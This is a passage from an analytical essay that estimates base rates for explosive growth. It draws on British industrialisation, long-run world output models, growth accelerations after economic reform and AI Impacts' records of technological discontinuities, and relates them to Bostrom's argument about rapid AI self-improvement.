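The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that Britain's total output growth rose from well under 1% a year before 1780 to a little under 2% in the early nineteenth century. Their papers, including *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution* (1992), revised older accounts of a sudden takeoff in the 1780s. Cotton and iron production grew very fast, but these industries were at first too small to raise total output much. Income per head rose more slowly than total output because the population was also growing.

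Broadberry and colleagues' estimates of British income per head rise just as gently, from $1,563 in 1700 to $1,710 in 1750, $2,080 in 1800 and $2,997 in 1850. The table below uses growth rates from their figures for each country to show what an observer with perfect statistics would have known at four dates, and what happened next.

| Economy and date | Growth in income per head just before | What income per head did next |
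|---|---|---|
| Song China, 1020 | 0.4% a year for 40 years | fell 16% by 1120 |
| Dutch Republic, 1600 | 1.0% a year for 30 years | rose 1% by 1700 |
| Britain, 1700 | 0.8% a year for 50 years | rose 33% by 1800 |
| Britain, 1800 | 0.4% a year for 50 years | rose 44% by 1850 |

Judged by recent growth alone, Britain in 1800 looked no more promising than Song China in 1020 and much less promising than the Dutch Republic in 1600. The comparison favours China and the Dutch because the table shows them near their peaks. But nobody at the time could have known that these were peaks, and the growth rate did not show which economy would keep growing.

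A longer record might have helped to tell the three cases apart. In *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, a survey of this research, Broadberry found that British income per head had also grown in the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries, while the population was falling. It held steady in between, even though the population recovered. In most earlier societies, population growth left less land per person and incomes sank back towards subsistence. Britain's advantage before 1750 was that it kept its gains. But the Dutch had kept theirs too, so this pattern would at best have ruled out Song China.

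### Why growth lasted in Britain

Explanations of Britain's success differ in how much of it a contemporary could have noticed. Robert Allen argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that British wages were unusually high and coal unusually cheap. Early steam engines burned a great deal of coal to save a little labour, so they were profitable in Britain and almost nowhere else. Engineers then improved the engines until they were profitable elsewhere too. Merchants could see the incentive because they knew what wages and coal cost, but they could not have known how far the engines would improve. Without those improvements, the incentive would have produced only a few pumps at coal mines.

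In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) and later books, Joel Mokyr emphasised what he called useful knowledge. People had long known that certain techniques worked, but in the eighteenth century more of them learned why, and scientific societies, handbooks and lectures spread this knowledge to craftsmen who could apply it. Improvements could then build on each other, whereas progress from earlier inventions had stalled. Contemporaries could see the societies and books, but France and other countries had them too, and nobody could measure whether enough knowledge had reached enough workshops.

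Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the Yangzi Delta, the most developed part of China, was about as rich as the richest parts of Europe until late in the eighteenth century. Both regions were running short of land for food, fibre and fuel. Britain escaped because it had coal close to its industries and colonies in the Americas that supplied cotton, sugar and timber. On his account, an observer who compared only the two economies' workshops and markets would have missed Britain's advantage.

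Later data suggest that Europe pulled ahead of China earlier than Pomeranz first argued. Broadberry and colleagues estimated income in the Yangzi Delta by assuming that it was always 75% above the Chinese average, as it was in the 1820s. By this estimate, Dutch income was 49% higher than the delta's in 1750 and 83% higher by 1770. Pomeranz now prefers to date the divergence to between 1700 and 1750. If it began that early, coal-powered industry cannot have started it, though coal may still explain why Europe's growth continued.

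Goldstone's explanation combines several of these factors: engines that ran on fossil fuel, experimental science, and a wide class of craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood mechanics. In the Journal of World History article, he concluded that this combination developed only in Britain and was unlikely to have developed anywhere else. If so, most favourable periods lacked a necessary ingredient, and we would expect a low success rate among them. But historians identified the ingredient after they knew the result, and Allen, Mokyr and Pomeranz still disagree about what it was. A forecaster in 1750 would have had a longer list of candidates and less evidence for choosing between them.

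### Separate growth modes or one accelerating curve

The national records do not show whether industrialisation was a separate event or the latest part of a much older acceleration. If it was part of an older acceleration, farming and industry count as one case of explosive change instead of two, which affects the base rate.

The economist Robin Hanson takes the first view. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry) described them well. Output grows at a constant percentage rate within each mode. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings, and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. A faster mode starts too small to notice and eventually dominates the total. The transition to farming was abrupt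 because farming could replace hunting, but the transition to industry was smoother because industry still needed farms. This agrees with the AI Impacts search, which found abrupt breaks in world output only after farming began.

Hanson concluded, with little confidence, that another growth mode might appear within a century and double output in days. If output now doubles every 15 years, a mode a hundred times as fast would double it every 55 days. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a mailing-list post written a few months before the paper's first version, he had predicted a doubling time between one month and four years. The range is wide because the forecast extrapolates from only two transitions, the arrivals of farming and industry.

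The economist Michael Kremer took the second view in a 1993 paper on world population. More people have more ideas, and any number of people can use the same idea. Better technology then feeds more people, who have still more ideas. This feedback makes the population's growth rate rise with its size, and Kremer found the two to be roughly proportional over most of history.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, tested a more general version on world output since 10,000 BC. In simplified form, the model is

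growth rate = s · y^B

where y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. This is the equation used earlier for machine intelligence, with B equal to a − 1, so any B above zero sends output to infinity on a definite date. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. The full model also includes random shocks, so that a plague or a run of bad harvests can delay everything after it. Most of the historical observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicted from earlier ones, which is a close fit.

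Projected forward, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Roodman reads this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, rather than as a literal forecast. He thinks it could either accelerate greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to 2,000 years of population data, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1% a year, because families had fewer children as they grew richer. More output therefore no longer leads to more people, which removes part of the feedback that Kremer described.

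Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, challenged the single curve in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, questioning whether growth had really been proportional to output for most of history before the twentieth century. The figures for early periods are too poor to show whether growth was already speeding up in the centuries before industrialisation. Radiocarbon evidence suggests that farming accelerated growth separately in different regions rather than in one smooth worldwide process. Garfinkel also argued that Kremer's main statistical result shows only that population growth has risen over time, which was already well known. Of the alternatives to the single curve, he thought it most likely that growth in each era was irregular and stayed below a rough ceiling.

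In a reply under the post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any value above zero is enough for growth to accelerate towards infinity. He also defended Kremer, who had checked whether his model's errors were independent. If the curve had the wrong shape, the errors would cluster, with the model too low for centuries and then too high. The model would not automatically pass this check just because growth had risen.

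But Roodman acknowledged that his model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a one-in-ten chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was. He also accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, all of which may lie in the past. He argued that this does not make a future explosion less likely, because Hanson's modes also point to one if each new mode arrives sooner and grows faster. In another reply, the writer, apparently Christiano, accepted that the data before industrialisation are too weak to settle the matter. He suggested that world output can seem to jump when one small region grows much faster than the rest and eventually becomes a large part of the total. That would make the Industrial Revolution look abrupt in world figures even if British growth had risen gradually.

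Holden Karnofsky's argument about the importance of this century uses the accelerating curve. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, his best guess is that the data fit the curve reasonably well, but ambiguously. That seems fair for the period since about 1500. Garfinkel's objection is strong for earlier millennia, because the output figures are largely guesswork, and a model that fits them closely may mainly reproduce the assumptions behind them.

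Some economists doubt that productivity grows even exponentially. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) again found that the additive model predicts productivity better than an exponential one. Like Hanson's account, this one has a few breaks, but the percentage growth rate falls between them. It does not directly contradict Roodman, because total output also depends on the number of people and machines.

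### Both rules applied to world output

In a short post, *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano made the case for acceleration by listing how long world output took to double, starting in AD 1. The lengths are rounded. The table adds the average growth rate and compares each doubling with the fastest earlier one. The strict rule applies only if the earlier doubling took more than four times as long as the later one.

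| Doubling ended in | Length in years | Growth per year | Fastest earlier doubling divided by this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% | – |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.12% | 1.7 |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35% | 3.0 |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% | 2.0 |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% | 2.5 |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% | 1.0 |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% | 2.0 |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% | 1.3 |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% | 0.75 |

No doubling meets the strict rule. The one that ended in 1765 comes closest. It was three times as fast as any earlier doubling, and it ended before steam power had much effect on world output.

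The loose rule gives a different answer. Growth averaged 0.12% a year between 1000 and 1570, so a fivefold rise means about 0.6% a year. Growth exceeded that level during the doubling from 1765 to 1860 and the next two doublings, so world output had gone through an explosive transition by 1940. There may even have been a second transition under this rule, because the doubling times after 1940 were 20, 15 and 20 years, each at most a fifth of the 100 years before 1860. But Christiano's dates put that earlier doubling at 95 years, which means the second transition narrowly fails. It would in any case consist partly of post-1950 growth spurts in countries that were catching up.

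The most recent doublings on the list were slower than the curve predicts. If each doubling took 68% as long as the last, the 15-year doubling that ended in 1975 should have been followed by one of about 10 years and then one of about 7. The next one took 20 years, and the one after that took longer. A commenter under Christiano's post argued that this slowdown has no precedent, since three doublings had until then always brought faster growth, and that the growth rate may already have peaked. Christiano expected acceleration to resume between about 2025 and 2075, because he trusted the long record more than the latest forty years.

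He took the figures from DeLong's estimates and said that he had hardly checked them. They leave out DeLong's adjustment for the value of new kinds of goods, so they show slower modern growth than official statistics do. In Roodman's figures, for example, output doubles between 2000 and 2019. Figures with faster recent growth would make the slowdown smaller, but they would not produce the doubling times of a few years that the accelerating curve requires.

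### Coding

For the three national cases the tracked quantity is income per head, because total output can grow simply by adding people.

| | Song China | Dutch Republic | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rising effort* | yes: more people, a larger state, more mining | yes: more trade and investment | yes: more investment and more inventors |
| *Falling difficulty* | yes: champa rice, printing, better iron-making | yes: cheap peat, cheap credit | yes: coal, steam engines, practical science |
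| *Feedback* | weak: extra food went to extra people | moderate: profits financed more trade | strong: engines drained the mines that fuelled them |
| *Outcome* | neither rule | neither rule | loose rule only |

British income per head grew by about 0.1% a year between 1270 and 1650 and by 0.7% a year between 1800 and 1850. It has since risen more than eightfold, so it meets the loose rule, but it fails the strict one. Income took about 350 years to double after 1348. The next doubling would have had to take less than 90 years to pass, but it took about 155.

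One favourable period in three therefore led to an explosive transition under the loose rule, and none did under the strict rule. Adding medieval Europe and Qing China from Goldstone's list would lower the loose share to one in five, although the Qing figures make Qing China a doubtful case. Counting the Dutch Republic as an early stage of the British success, rather than as a separate failure, would instead raise the loose share to one in two. *Urbanization, citizenship and economic growth in the long run* reports that many scholars see British industrialisation as the outcome of advances that began in the medieval Low Countries and Italy.

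Belgium, Germany, the United States, Japan and other countries industrialised after Britain, but they are not independent successes. They could buy British machines, hire British mechanics and copy methods that already worked, and British competition and military power gave their governments strong reasons to try. Britain's success created much of the rising effort and falling difficulty in these countries, just as Near Eastern farmers brought their crops to Atlantic Europe. Some had strengths of their own, and Japan had been growing since the 1720s, well before its reforms of 1868, but they were adopting industry rather than inventing it. Counting twenty such countries as separate successes would raise the loose share from 1 in 3 to 21 in 23, even though only Britain industrialised without an example to follow.

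## National economies after reform

Since 1950 many poorer countries have tried to follow the early industrialisers, and in the 1980s and 1990s many governments cut tariffs, lifted price controls and fought inflation in the hope of faster growth. Economists have used income statistics for more than a hundred economies in this period to count how many of the surges in growth followed a reform, and how many of the reforms were followed by a surge.

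### What counts as a growth acceleration

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched the records of 110 countries for large and lasting rises in the growth of income per head. A rise had to pass three tests:

- growth averages at least 3.5% a year over eight years
- this is at least 2 percentage points faster than over the preceding eight years
- income ends up above its earlier peak, which excludes mere recovery from a slump

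The study measured growth as the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of income, so that a single unusual year could not determine the result. If several neighbouring years qualified as the start of a change in growth, the study used the year where a bend in the line fitted the data best.

They found 83 accelerations that began between 1957 and 1992, in 60 of the 110 countries. Growth rose by 4.7 percentage points on average, enough to leave income almost 40% higher after eight years than it would otherwise have been. The list includes famous cases, such as South Korea in 1962 and China in 1978, and many that are little known outside the countries where they happened.

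The number of accelerations depends heavily on the eight-year requirement. A five-year requirement would have given 125, and a ten-year requirement only 37. Errors in the income data matter too. When the search was repeated with World Bank figures, 10 of the 56 accelerations that could be checked no longer qualified. Haiti's growth after 1990 was 12.7% a year in one dataset and −5.0% in the other.

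### How they dated reforms

Hausmann and colleagues identified economic reforms using an index that Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner created in 1995 and Romain Wacziarg and Karen Horn Welch later updated. The index classifies an economy as open or closed based on its tariffs and other trade barriers, whether it has a socialist system or state marketing boards, and how far the black-market price of foreign currency exceeds the official one. A reform begins when a country moves from closed to open. These dates are disputable, and the economist Stanley Fischer objected in 1995 that several were substantially wrong for the countries he knew well.

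Hausmann and colleagues identified political changes using the Polity IV dataset, which scores how democratic or autocratic each government is. They counted a three-point move in either direction, or a breakdown of the regime, as a regime change. The third kind of event they studied was an unusually large rise in a country's export prices relative to its import prices. For reforms and regime changes, they looked for an acceleration within about five years, allowing a year's leeway on its starting date.

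### Two shares that answer different questions

An acceleration began in 83 of the 3,097 country-years (one country observed for one year) in which one could have begun. For a country about which nothing else is known, that gives a chance of 2.7% a year, or about 25% per decade. The next table gives the shares for each kind of event.

| Event | Accelerations that had the event before or during them | Events with an acceleration during or after them |
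|---|---|---|
| Economic liberalisation | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| Political regime change | 50.6% | 13.6% |
| Improvement in export and import prices | 27.5% | 5.1% |

The paper prints only percentages for liberalisation, but they fit a simple count of 83 accelerations, 66 liberalisations and 12 cases of both:

share of accelerations preceded by reform = 12 / 83 = 14.5%

share of reforms followed by acceleration = 12 / 66 = 18.2%

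The share of accelerations that followed a reform and the share of reforms that were followed by an acceleration have the same numerator but different denominators. Explaining past accelerations requires the first share, while forecasting what will happen after a reform requires the second. For liberalisation, the two happen to be close because there were nearly as many reforms as accelerations.

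About 42 of the 83 accelerations came with or after a regime change, but roughly 270 of the 310 or so regime changes led to no acceleration. Per event, an acceleration was slightly more likely after a liberalisation than after a regime change. Someone who studied only the accelerations would be selecting on the outcome, and would conclude instead that political upheaval is the best sign of coming growth and that economic reform hardly matters.

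Accelerations followed 18.2% of liberalisations, barely more than would be expected without any reform. An acceleration counted as following a reform if it began in any of about seven years. With a 2.7% chance of one beginning each year, the chance over seven years is about 17%. This benchmark is rough because accelerations were more common in some decades than in others. The paper's regressions allow for that by comparing countries within the same year. In the main regression, liberalisation raised the chance of being at the start of an acceleration by about 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero, while a regime change raised it by about 5.

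All the predictors together predicted accelerations poorly. The model gave an average probability of 10.1% for the accelerations that occurred, compared with 6.6% for a country in an ordinary year.

Reform looks better as a predictor of lasting growth. Of the 69 accelerations with a long enough later record, 37 were followed by another decade of growth above 2% a year. In the regressions, liberalisation made a lasting acceleration significantly more likely, while favourable prices and financial deregulation predicted only accelerations that faded. Still, only 6 of 66 liberalisations (9.1%) were followed by a lasting acceleration.

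### A wider definition of reform

In *Growth Accelerations Strategies*, a Harvard Growth Lab paper, Peruzzi and Terzi (2018) repeated the exercise with 135 accelerations between 1962 and 2002. They defined a "break" as a one-year change among the largest 5% in a country's own history, and recorded any breaks in the year an acceleration began or the two years before. The breaks covered economic policy, political institutions, natural resources, investment and luck. Under this definition, a cut in inflation from 14% to 10% could count as a break in South Africa but not in Mexico.

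Looking back, 80% of accelerations followed at least one of these breaks, and 59% followed a break in economic policy. To check whether this was a coincidence, Peruzzi and Terzi drew 500 random sets of 135 dates with the same mix of regions and decades. Every random set had more dates without a preceding break than the real data did.

Peruzzi and Terzi found that breaks in "supply-side" policy, such as freeing trade or deregulating banks, came before 45.2% of accelerations, but an acceleration began within two years of only 10.9% of such breaks. The figures for "demand-side" policy, such as lower inflation or a cheaper currency, were 40.0% and 11.4%. The highest share of breaks followed by an acceleration, in any category, was 12.4%, for jumps in income from natural resources. They concluded that takeoffs remain extremely hard to engineer, because roughly nine in ten of the standard policy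 changes were not followed by one.

Their comparison with the base rate overstates the effect of reform, however. They describe the best combinations of policies as raising the chance of an acceleration about eightfold, from 1.43%. But 1.43% is the chance in a single year, and they allowed three calendar years for the acceleration to begin. The chance over three years is about 4%, so a supply-side reform multiplies it by two and a half. Even this may be too high, because they counted breaks only in countries that had at least one acceleration, which leaves out countries that reformed and never took off.

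The share of accelerations preceded by reform was higher in this study than in the older one (45.2% against 14.5%), while the share of reforms followed by acceleration was lower (10.9% against 18.2%). The studies differ in several ways, but a broader definition of reform would have both effects, because it would include more reforms that preceded accelerations and many more that did not.

Combining several reforms did not help much. A supply-side reform followed by a demand-side one had a success rate of 12.3%, which rose to 18.8% when investment also surged, but few such improvements were statistically significant. The strongest accelerations tended to follow a few well-chosen changes, and no single kind of policy predicted how strong an acceleration would be.

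### Whether reform raised growth at all

A reform can be worthwhile without setting off an acceleration in growth. By the early 2000s, most economists doubted that the market reforms promoted by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, known as the "Washington Consensus", were even worthwhile. Africa and Latin America had adopted some of these reforms and had hardly grown. William Easterly, a former World Bank economist, was one of the leading sceptics.

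Easterly's *In Search of Reforms for Growth* (2019) revisited the question with data up to 2015. He measured policy outcomes and set thresholds for extremely bad outcomes, such as inflation above 40% a year or a black-market premium on foreign currency above 40%. Until the early 1990s, more than 35% of countries had at least one extreme outcome. Such outcomes almost disappeared afterwards.

Growth recovered in the same countries. The 92 countries with an extreme policy at some point in 1980–1998 grew by 0.7% a year per head in that period and by 2.1% in 1999–2015. In the 52 countries without one, growth slowed from 2.3% to 1.7%. Easterly estimated how growth varied with each kind of bad policy and applied the estimates to Africa and Latin America. The improvement in policy predicted 1.3 points of Africa's 1.8-point recovery and all of Latin America's 1.7-point recovery.

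When he ran the same analysis on the data available in 1998, better policy predicted none of the improvement in either region. The old pessimism was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but much of the reform had not yet happened, and growth had had little time to respond. In a summary for the Cato Institute, he called the earlier verdict "premature pessimism" and applied the criticism to his own work too.

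Easterly reversed the claim that reform had failed, but he did not claim that reform caused the recovery. Growth may have improved policy, or something else may have improved both. Some recovery was likely even without reform. As Lant Pritchett notes in *Institutions, growth accelerations and growth collapses*, a country's growth in one decade is a weak predictor of its growth in the next, with a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3, so slow growers tend to speed up and fast ones to slow down. That would narrow the gap between Easterly's two groups but would not by itself explain why the reformers moved ahead. His results are robust only for extreme policies. Countries with moderately bad policies did not clearly grow more slowly, and he neither dismisses the Washington Consensus nor considers it vindicated.

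*Big reforms, big returns?* (Alessio Terzi and Marco Pasquale Marrazzo, 2026) also found a modest benefit from reform. It examined 23 large reform programmes between 1961 and 2000, comparing each reforming country with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the reform. There was little effect at first, but after ten years income per head was on average 6 percentage points above the comparison, with large differences between countries. That is roughly 0.6 points of extra growth a year, less than a third of the minimum rise in Hausmann and colleagues' definition.

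The newer research is therefore compatible with the low success rates. Growth in Easterly's reforming countries rose by an average of 1.4 points, to 2.1% a year, which would fail both the 2-point and the 3.5% tests for an acceleration. Reform probably helps a typical country a little, but accelerations remain the exception.

### From accelerations to explosive transitions

A growth acceleration is much milder than an explosive transition. Eight years of growth at 3.5% raise income by 32%, which is less than half a doubling. The loose rule requires the growth rate to rise fivefold and stay there for three doublings. At 3.5% a year, three doublings take about 60 years.

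In most modern economies, explosive transitions can be no more frequent than accelerations. If an economy already grows by 0.7% a year or more, a fivefold rise takes it to at least 3.5%, so a lasting explosive transition would first appear as an acceleration. If 18% of liberalisations lead to an acceleration within a few years, at most 18% can lead to an explosive transition in that time. With only 66 reforms, the margin of error runs from about 11% to 29%, even if the reforms were independent. This limit does not apply to older and slower transitions such as Britain's, which met the loose rule with growth far below 3.5% a year.

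Very few countries come near the loose rule. Three doublings take 53 years at 4% a year, and Pritchett names only nine economies that averaged more than 4% over their post-war records, all in East and Southeast Asia except Botswana. Some, such as Taiwan and Singapore, were already growing by more than 3% a year before their accelerations, so their growth never rose fivefold. Even China falls just short of a fivefold rise. In Hausmann and colleagues' data, its growth went from 1.7% a year before 1978 to 6.7%, and then to 8.0% after 1990, which is 4.7 times the starting rate.

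South Korea is the strongest candidate for explosive growth after reform. Its growth rose from 0.6% to 6.9% a year in 1962 and was still 4.4% in the slower years before 1984, seven times the starting rate. Income per head has since risen more than eightfold, so on these figures the country meets the loose rule. But Pritchett gives growth of 1.1% for 1955–1965, and measured against that rate, growth in the slower years falls short of the fivefold increase required. The strict rule cannot be applied to the first Korean doubling, which took about ten years, because it requires about forty years of earlier data and the series begins in 1953.

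Growth of this kind also depends on having richer countries to copy. A Korean firm in 1970 could buy machines and learn methods that richer countries had spent a century developing, so it could advance several times as fast as they had. As follower countries catch up, they have less left to copy. The rich countries have grown steadily by about 2% a year, and none of their reforms produced anything like Korean growth. Pritchett shows that extending Denmark's 1890–1901 trend for another century would have predicted its income in 2003 to within 3%.

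Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low difficulty resemble catch-up growth, since an AI that reads the world's libraries or expands onto existing computers uses what others have already built. The record of reforming economies is a reasonable guide to that stage. It suggests that rapid gains are possible, that they seldom come when expected, and that they end once catch-up is complete. The record is a poor guide to progress beyond the human frontier. Progress there could be slower than catch-up growth because there is no leader to copy, or faster because followers are limited by how far ahead the leaders are, while a machine improving itself would have no such limit.

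### Coding

The tracked quantity is income per head, and each of the 66 liberalisations counts as one period.

- *Rising effort:* probably, but with low confidence. Investment rose by about 16% around the start of accelerations, but Hausmann and colleagues did not report it for reforms that no acceleration followed.
- *Falling difficulty:* yes. Governments removed barriers to trade, and firms could copy foreign technology.
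- *Feedback:* moderate. Higher incomes paid for more investment, but the gains from copying shrank as countries caught up.
- *Outcome:* an ordinary acceleration after 12 of the 66. None demonstrably meets the strict rule, and at most a handful could meet the loose one.

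## Technology trends that jumped and trends that did not

National income covers thousands of goods and services, so even a dramatic advance in one barely changes the total. Records for a single technology, such as the longest bridge or the fastest Atlantic crossing, show abrupt change more clearly. AI Impacts collected dozens of these records to find out how often technological progress jumps.

### Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

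AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group substantially updated in 2020, calls a jump a "discontinuity" and measures it in years. The researchers estimate the past rate of progress, work out how long the new advance would have taken at that rate, and subtract the time it really took:

size of jump = (new record − old record) / past rate − years since the old record

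In the project's example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance only below a certain temperature, are a real example of a jump. Between 1911 and 1986, the highest known temperature limit rose from about 4 to 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), or 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, that superconducts up to 93 kelvin. At the earlier rate, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. It took one year, so progress jumped 140 years ahead of the trend.

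AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it is worth more. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record lies well outside any plausible continuation. Deciding whether a jump is robust is subjective, and so is choosing which curve to fit, because a trend that gets steeper could be one exponential or two straight lines.

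The measure also makes jumps rarer in trends that already move fast. A tenfold advance equals about 33 years of progress in a trend that doubles every decade, but less than 7 years in one that doubles every two years.

### The ten largest jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends, or 38 by the count on the project's main page. Ten events caused a large, robust jump in at least one trend.

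| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
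| Paris Gun | 1918 | greatest altitude of an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
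| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | warmest superconductor | 140 |

Five more robust jumps, of 10 to 100 years, came from the warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets that a rocket shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai (2009). Another 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least 10 years, but Grace did not call those jumps robust because the trends were too short or too noisy.

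Several famous inventions are missing from both lists. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely, and the drug that penicillin replaced seems to have worked almost as well, though it was much worse to take. American cotton production followed the same steep trend before and after Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793.

The Great Eastern, a British steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace could tell, it was built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. He meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand to fill it. It lost money for years until its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay the second telegraph cable. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for another forty years.

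The size of this jump depends on the choice of curve. No long record exists for ships in general, so AI Impacts compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships. If the warships' growth was exponential, the Great Eastern was about 400 years early. But their growth rate had been rising, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early, and it arrived about a decade before the curve reached infinity. Ships then stopped following this curve, which is the same kind that Roodman fitted to world output.

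The first non-stop transatlantic flight produced a jump in crossing speed because aeroplanes became fast before they could fly far enough to cross. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes got faster over the next sixteen years, but none of those gains counted towards the Atlantic record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean.

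Anyone who tracked the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump. Grace makes the same point about the intercontinental missile. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its path, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest aeroplane crossing on record at the time was 288 knots. Rockets could therefore improve gradually and still break the record by a huge margin on their first crossing.

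The telegraph jumps also depend on the measure. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

### How the choice of trends affects the rate

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained a large, robust jump. The researchers went looking for jumps, so this share is not an estimate for technology in general. They drew on their own knowledge, searched online and offered a reward for suggestions, then chose measures on which each candidate seemed likely to stand out. AI Impacts therefore describes the result as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The true share could still be higher, because the researchers covered some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

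On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 5% over fifty years. That average includes long stretches of early history with few data points. Nine of the ten events happened after 1850, so the modern rate for these trends must be higher. But it has not obviously kept rising, because seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

Grace concluded that jumps are more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Large, robust jumps made up 14% of the progress in an average trend.

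### Sempere's sample of 50 technologies

To avoid the selection problem, Nuño Sempere's *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* (2020) took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably didn't have jumps in mind. Sempere read about each technology and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big" (24% of the sample): aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA.

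That is a high rate for technologies that weren't chosen for having jumped, but Sempere's standard was looser. He did not measure most of these advances against an earlier trend. He counted aluminium because new processes made it cheap from 1886, and cars because Henry Ford sped up production. He counted petroleum, which people had used since ancient times, because its use took off around 1850, but that is closer to a change in growth rate than to a jump. Sempere acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them. He guessed that about a third of his 12 would pass AI Impacts' test, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%.

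A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the two projects had measured different stages of one process. Sempere had estimated how many technologies look like strong candidates for a jump, whereas the 32% was the share of strong candidates whose jumps were confirmed by measurement. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies, seven of which he had rated as big, and found large, robust jumps in three. If three in seven of his 12 were confirmed, about 5 of the 50 technologies would count as jumps. This is close to his own guess, although seven cases are too few to give much confidence.

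The same researcher thought that even this figure might be too high for a single technology, because a broad heading such as "robotics" covers many technologies and counts as a jump if any one of them jumped. Sempere then divided his database into broad and narrow headings and found big jumps in 24% of each. Only medium-sized jumps were more common under broad headings, at 29% compared with 10% under narrow ones.

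They also disagreed about how much evidence a jump needs. Sempere thought that by counting only robust jumps, AI Impacts excluded real ones with poor records, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. Grace had left it out because a similar fall seems to have occurred not long before, when paper replaced parchment. Another critic doubted the whole exercise because he thought anyone who digs through enough records can make almost any development look gradual. He suggested asking whether the effects were sudden for other people, as the arrival of large European ships was for the Aztecs. His point resembles Kokotajlo's objection to using world output, and it is a good reason not to treat a smooth curve as proof that a technology will be easy to adapt to. But his test does not help to estimate a base rate, because almost any important technology surprises somebody.

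Participants also disagreed about whether progress that came from higher spending counted as a jump. One held that OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 was not a jump, because OpenAI had paid for a larger model and got roughly the improvement that earlier results predicted. Another answered that several of AI Impacts' jumps had also come from sudden investment. The first accepted this but wanted to treat such jumps separately, because people can often forecast spending. He calculated that a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of 2020. Because the computing power in use was growing so fast, the project would still be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, which is too little to count as even a moderate jump by AI Impacts' measure.

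In Bostrom's terms, a jump in spending is a rise in optimisation power, and a jump in technology is a sign of falling recalcitrance. Bostrom expects both, so either would be evidence for his argument. But neither database consistently separates them. Sempere attributes the jump in radar to wartime development in several countries at once, and says the cost of Germany's V-2 rocket programme was comparable to that of the Manhattan Project. He does not mention effort for most of the other technologies.

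### Whether favourable conditions came before the jumps

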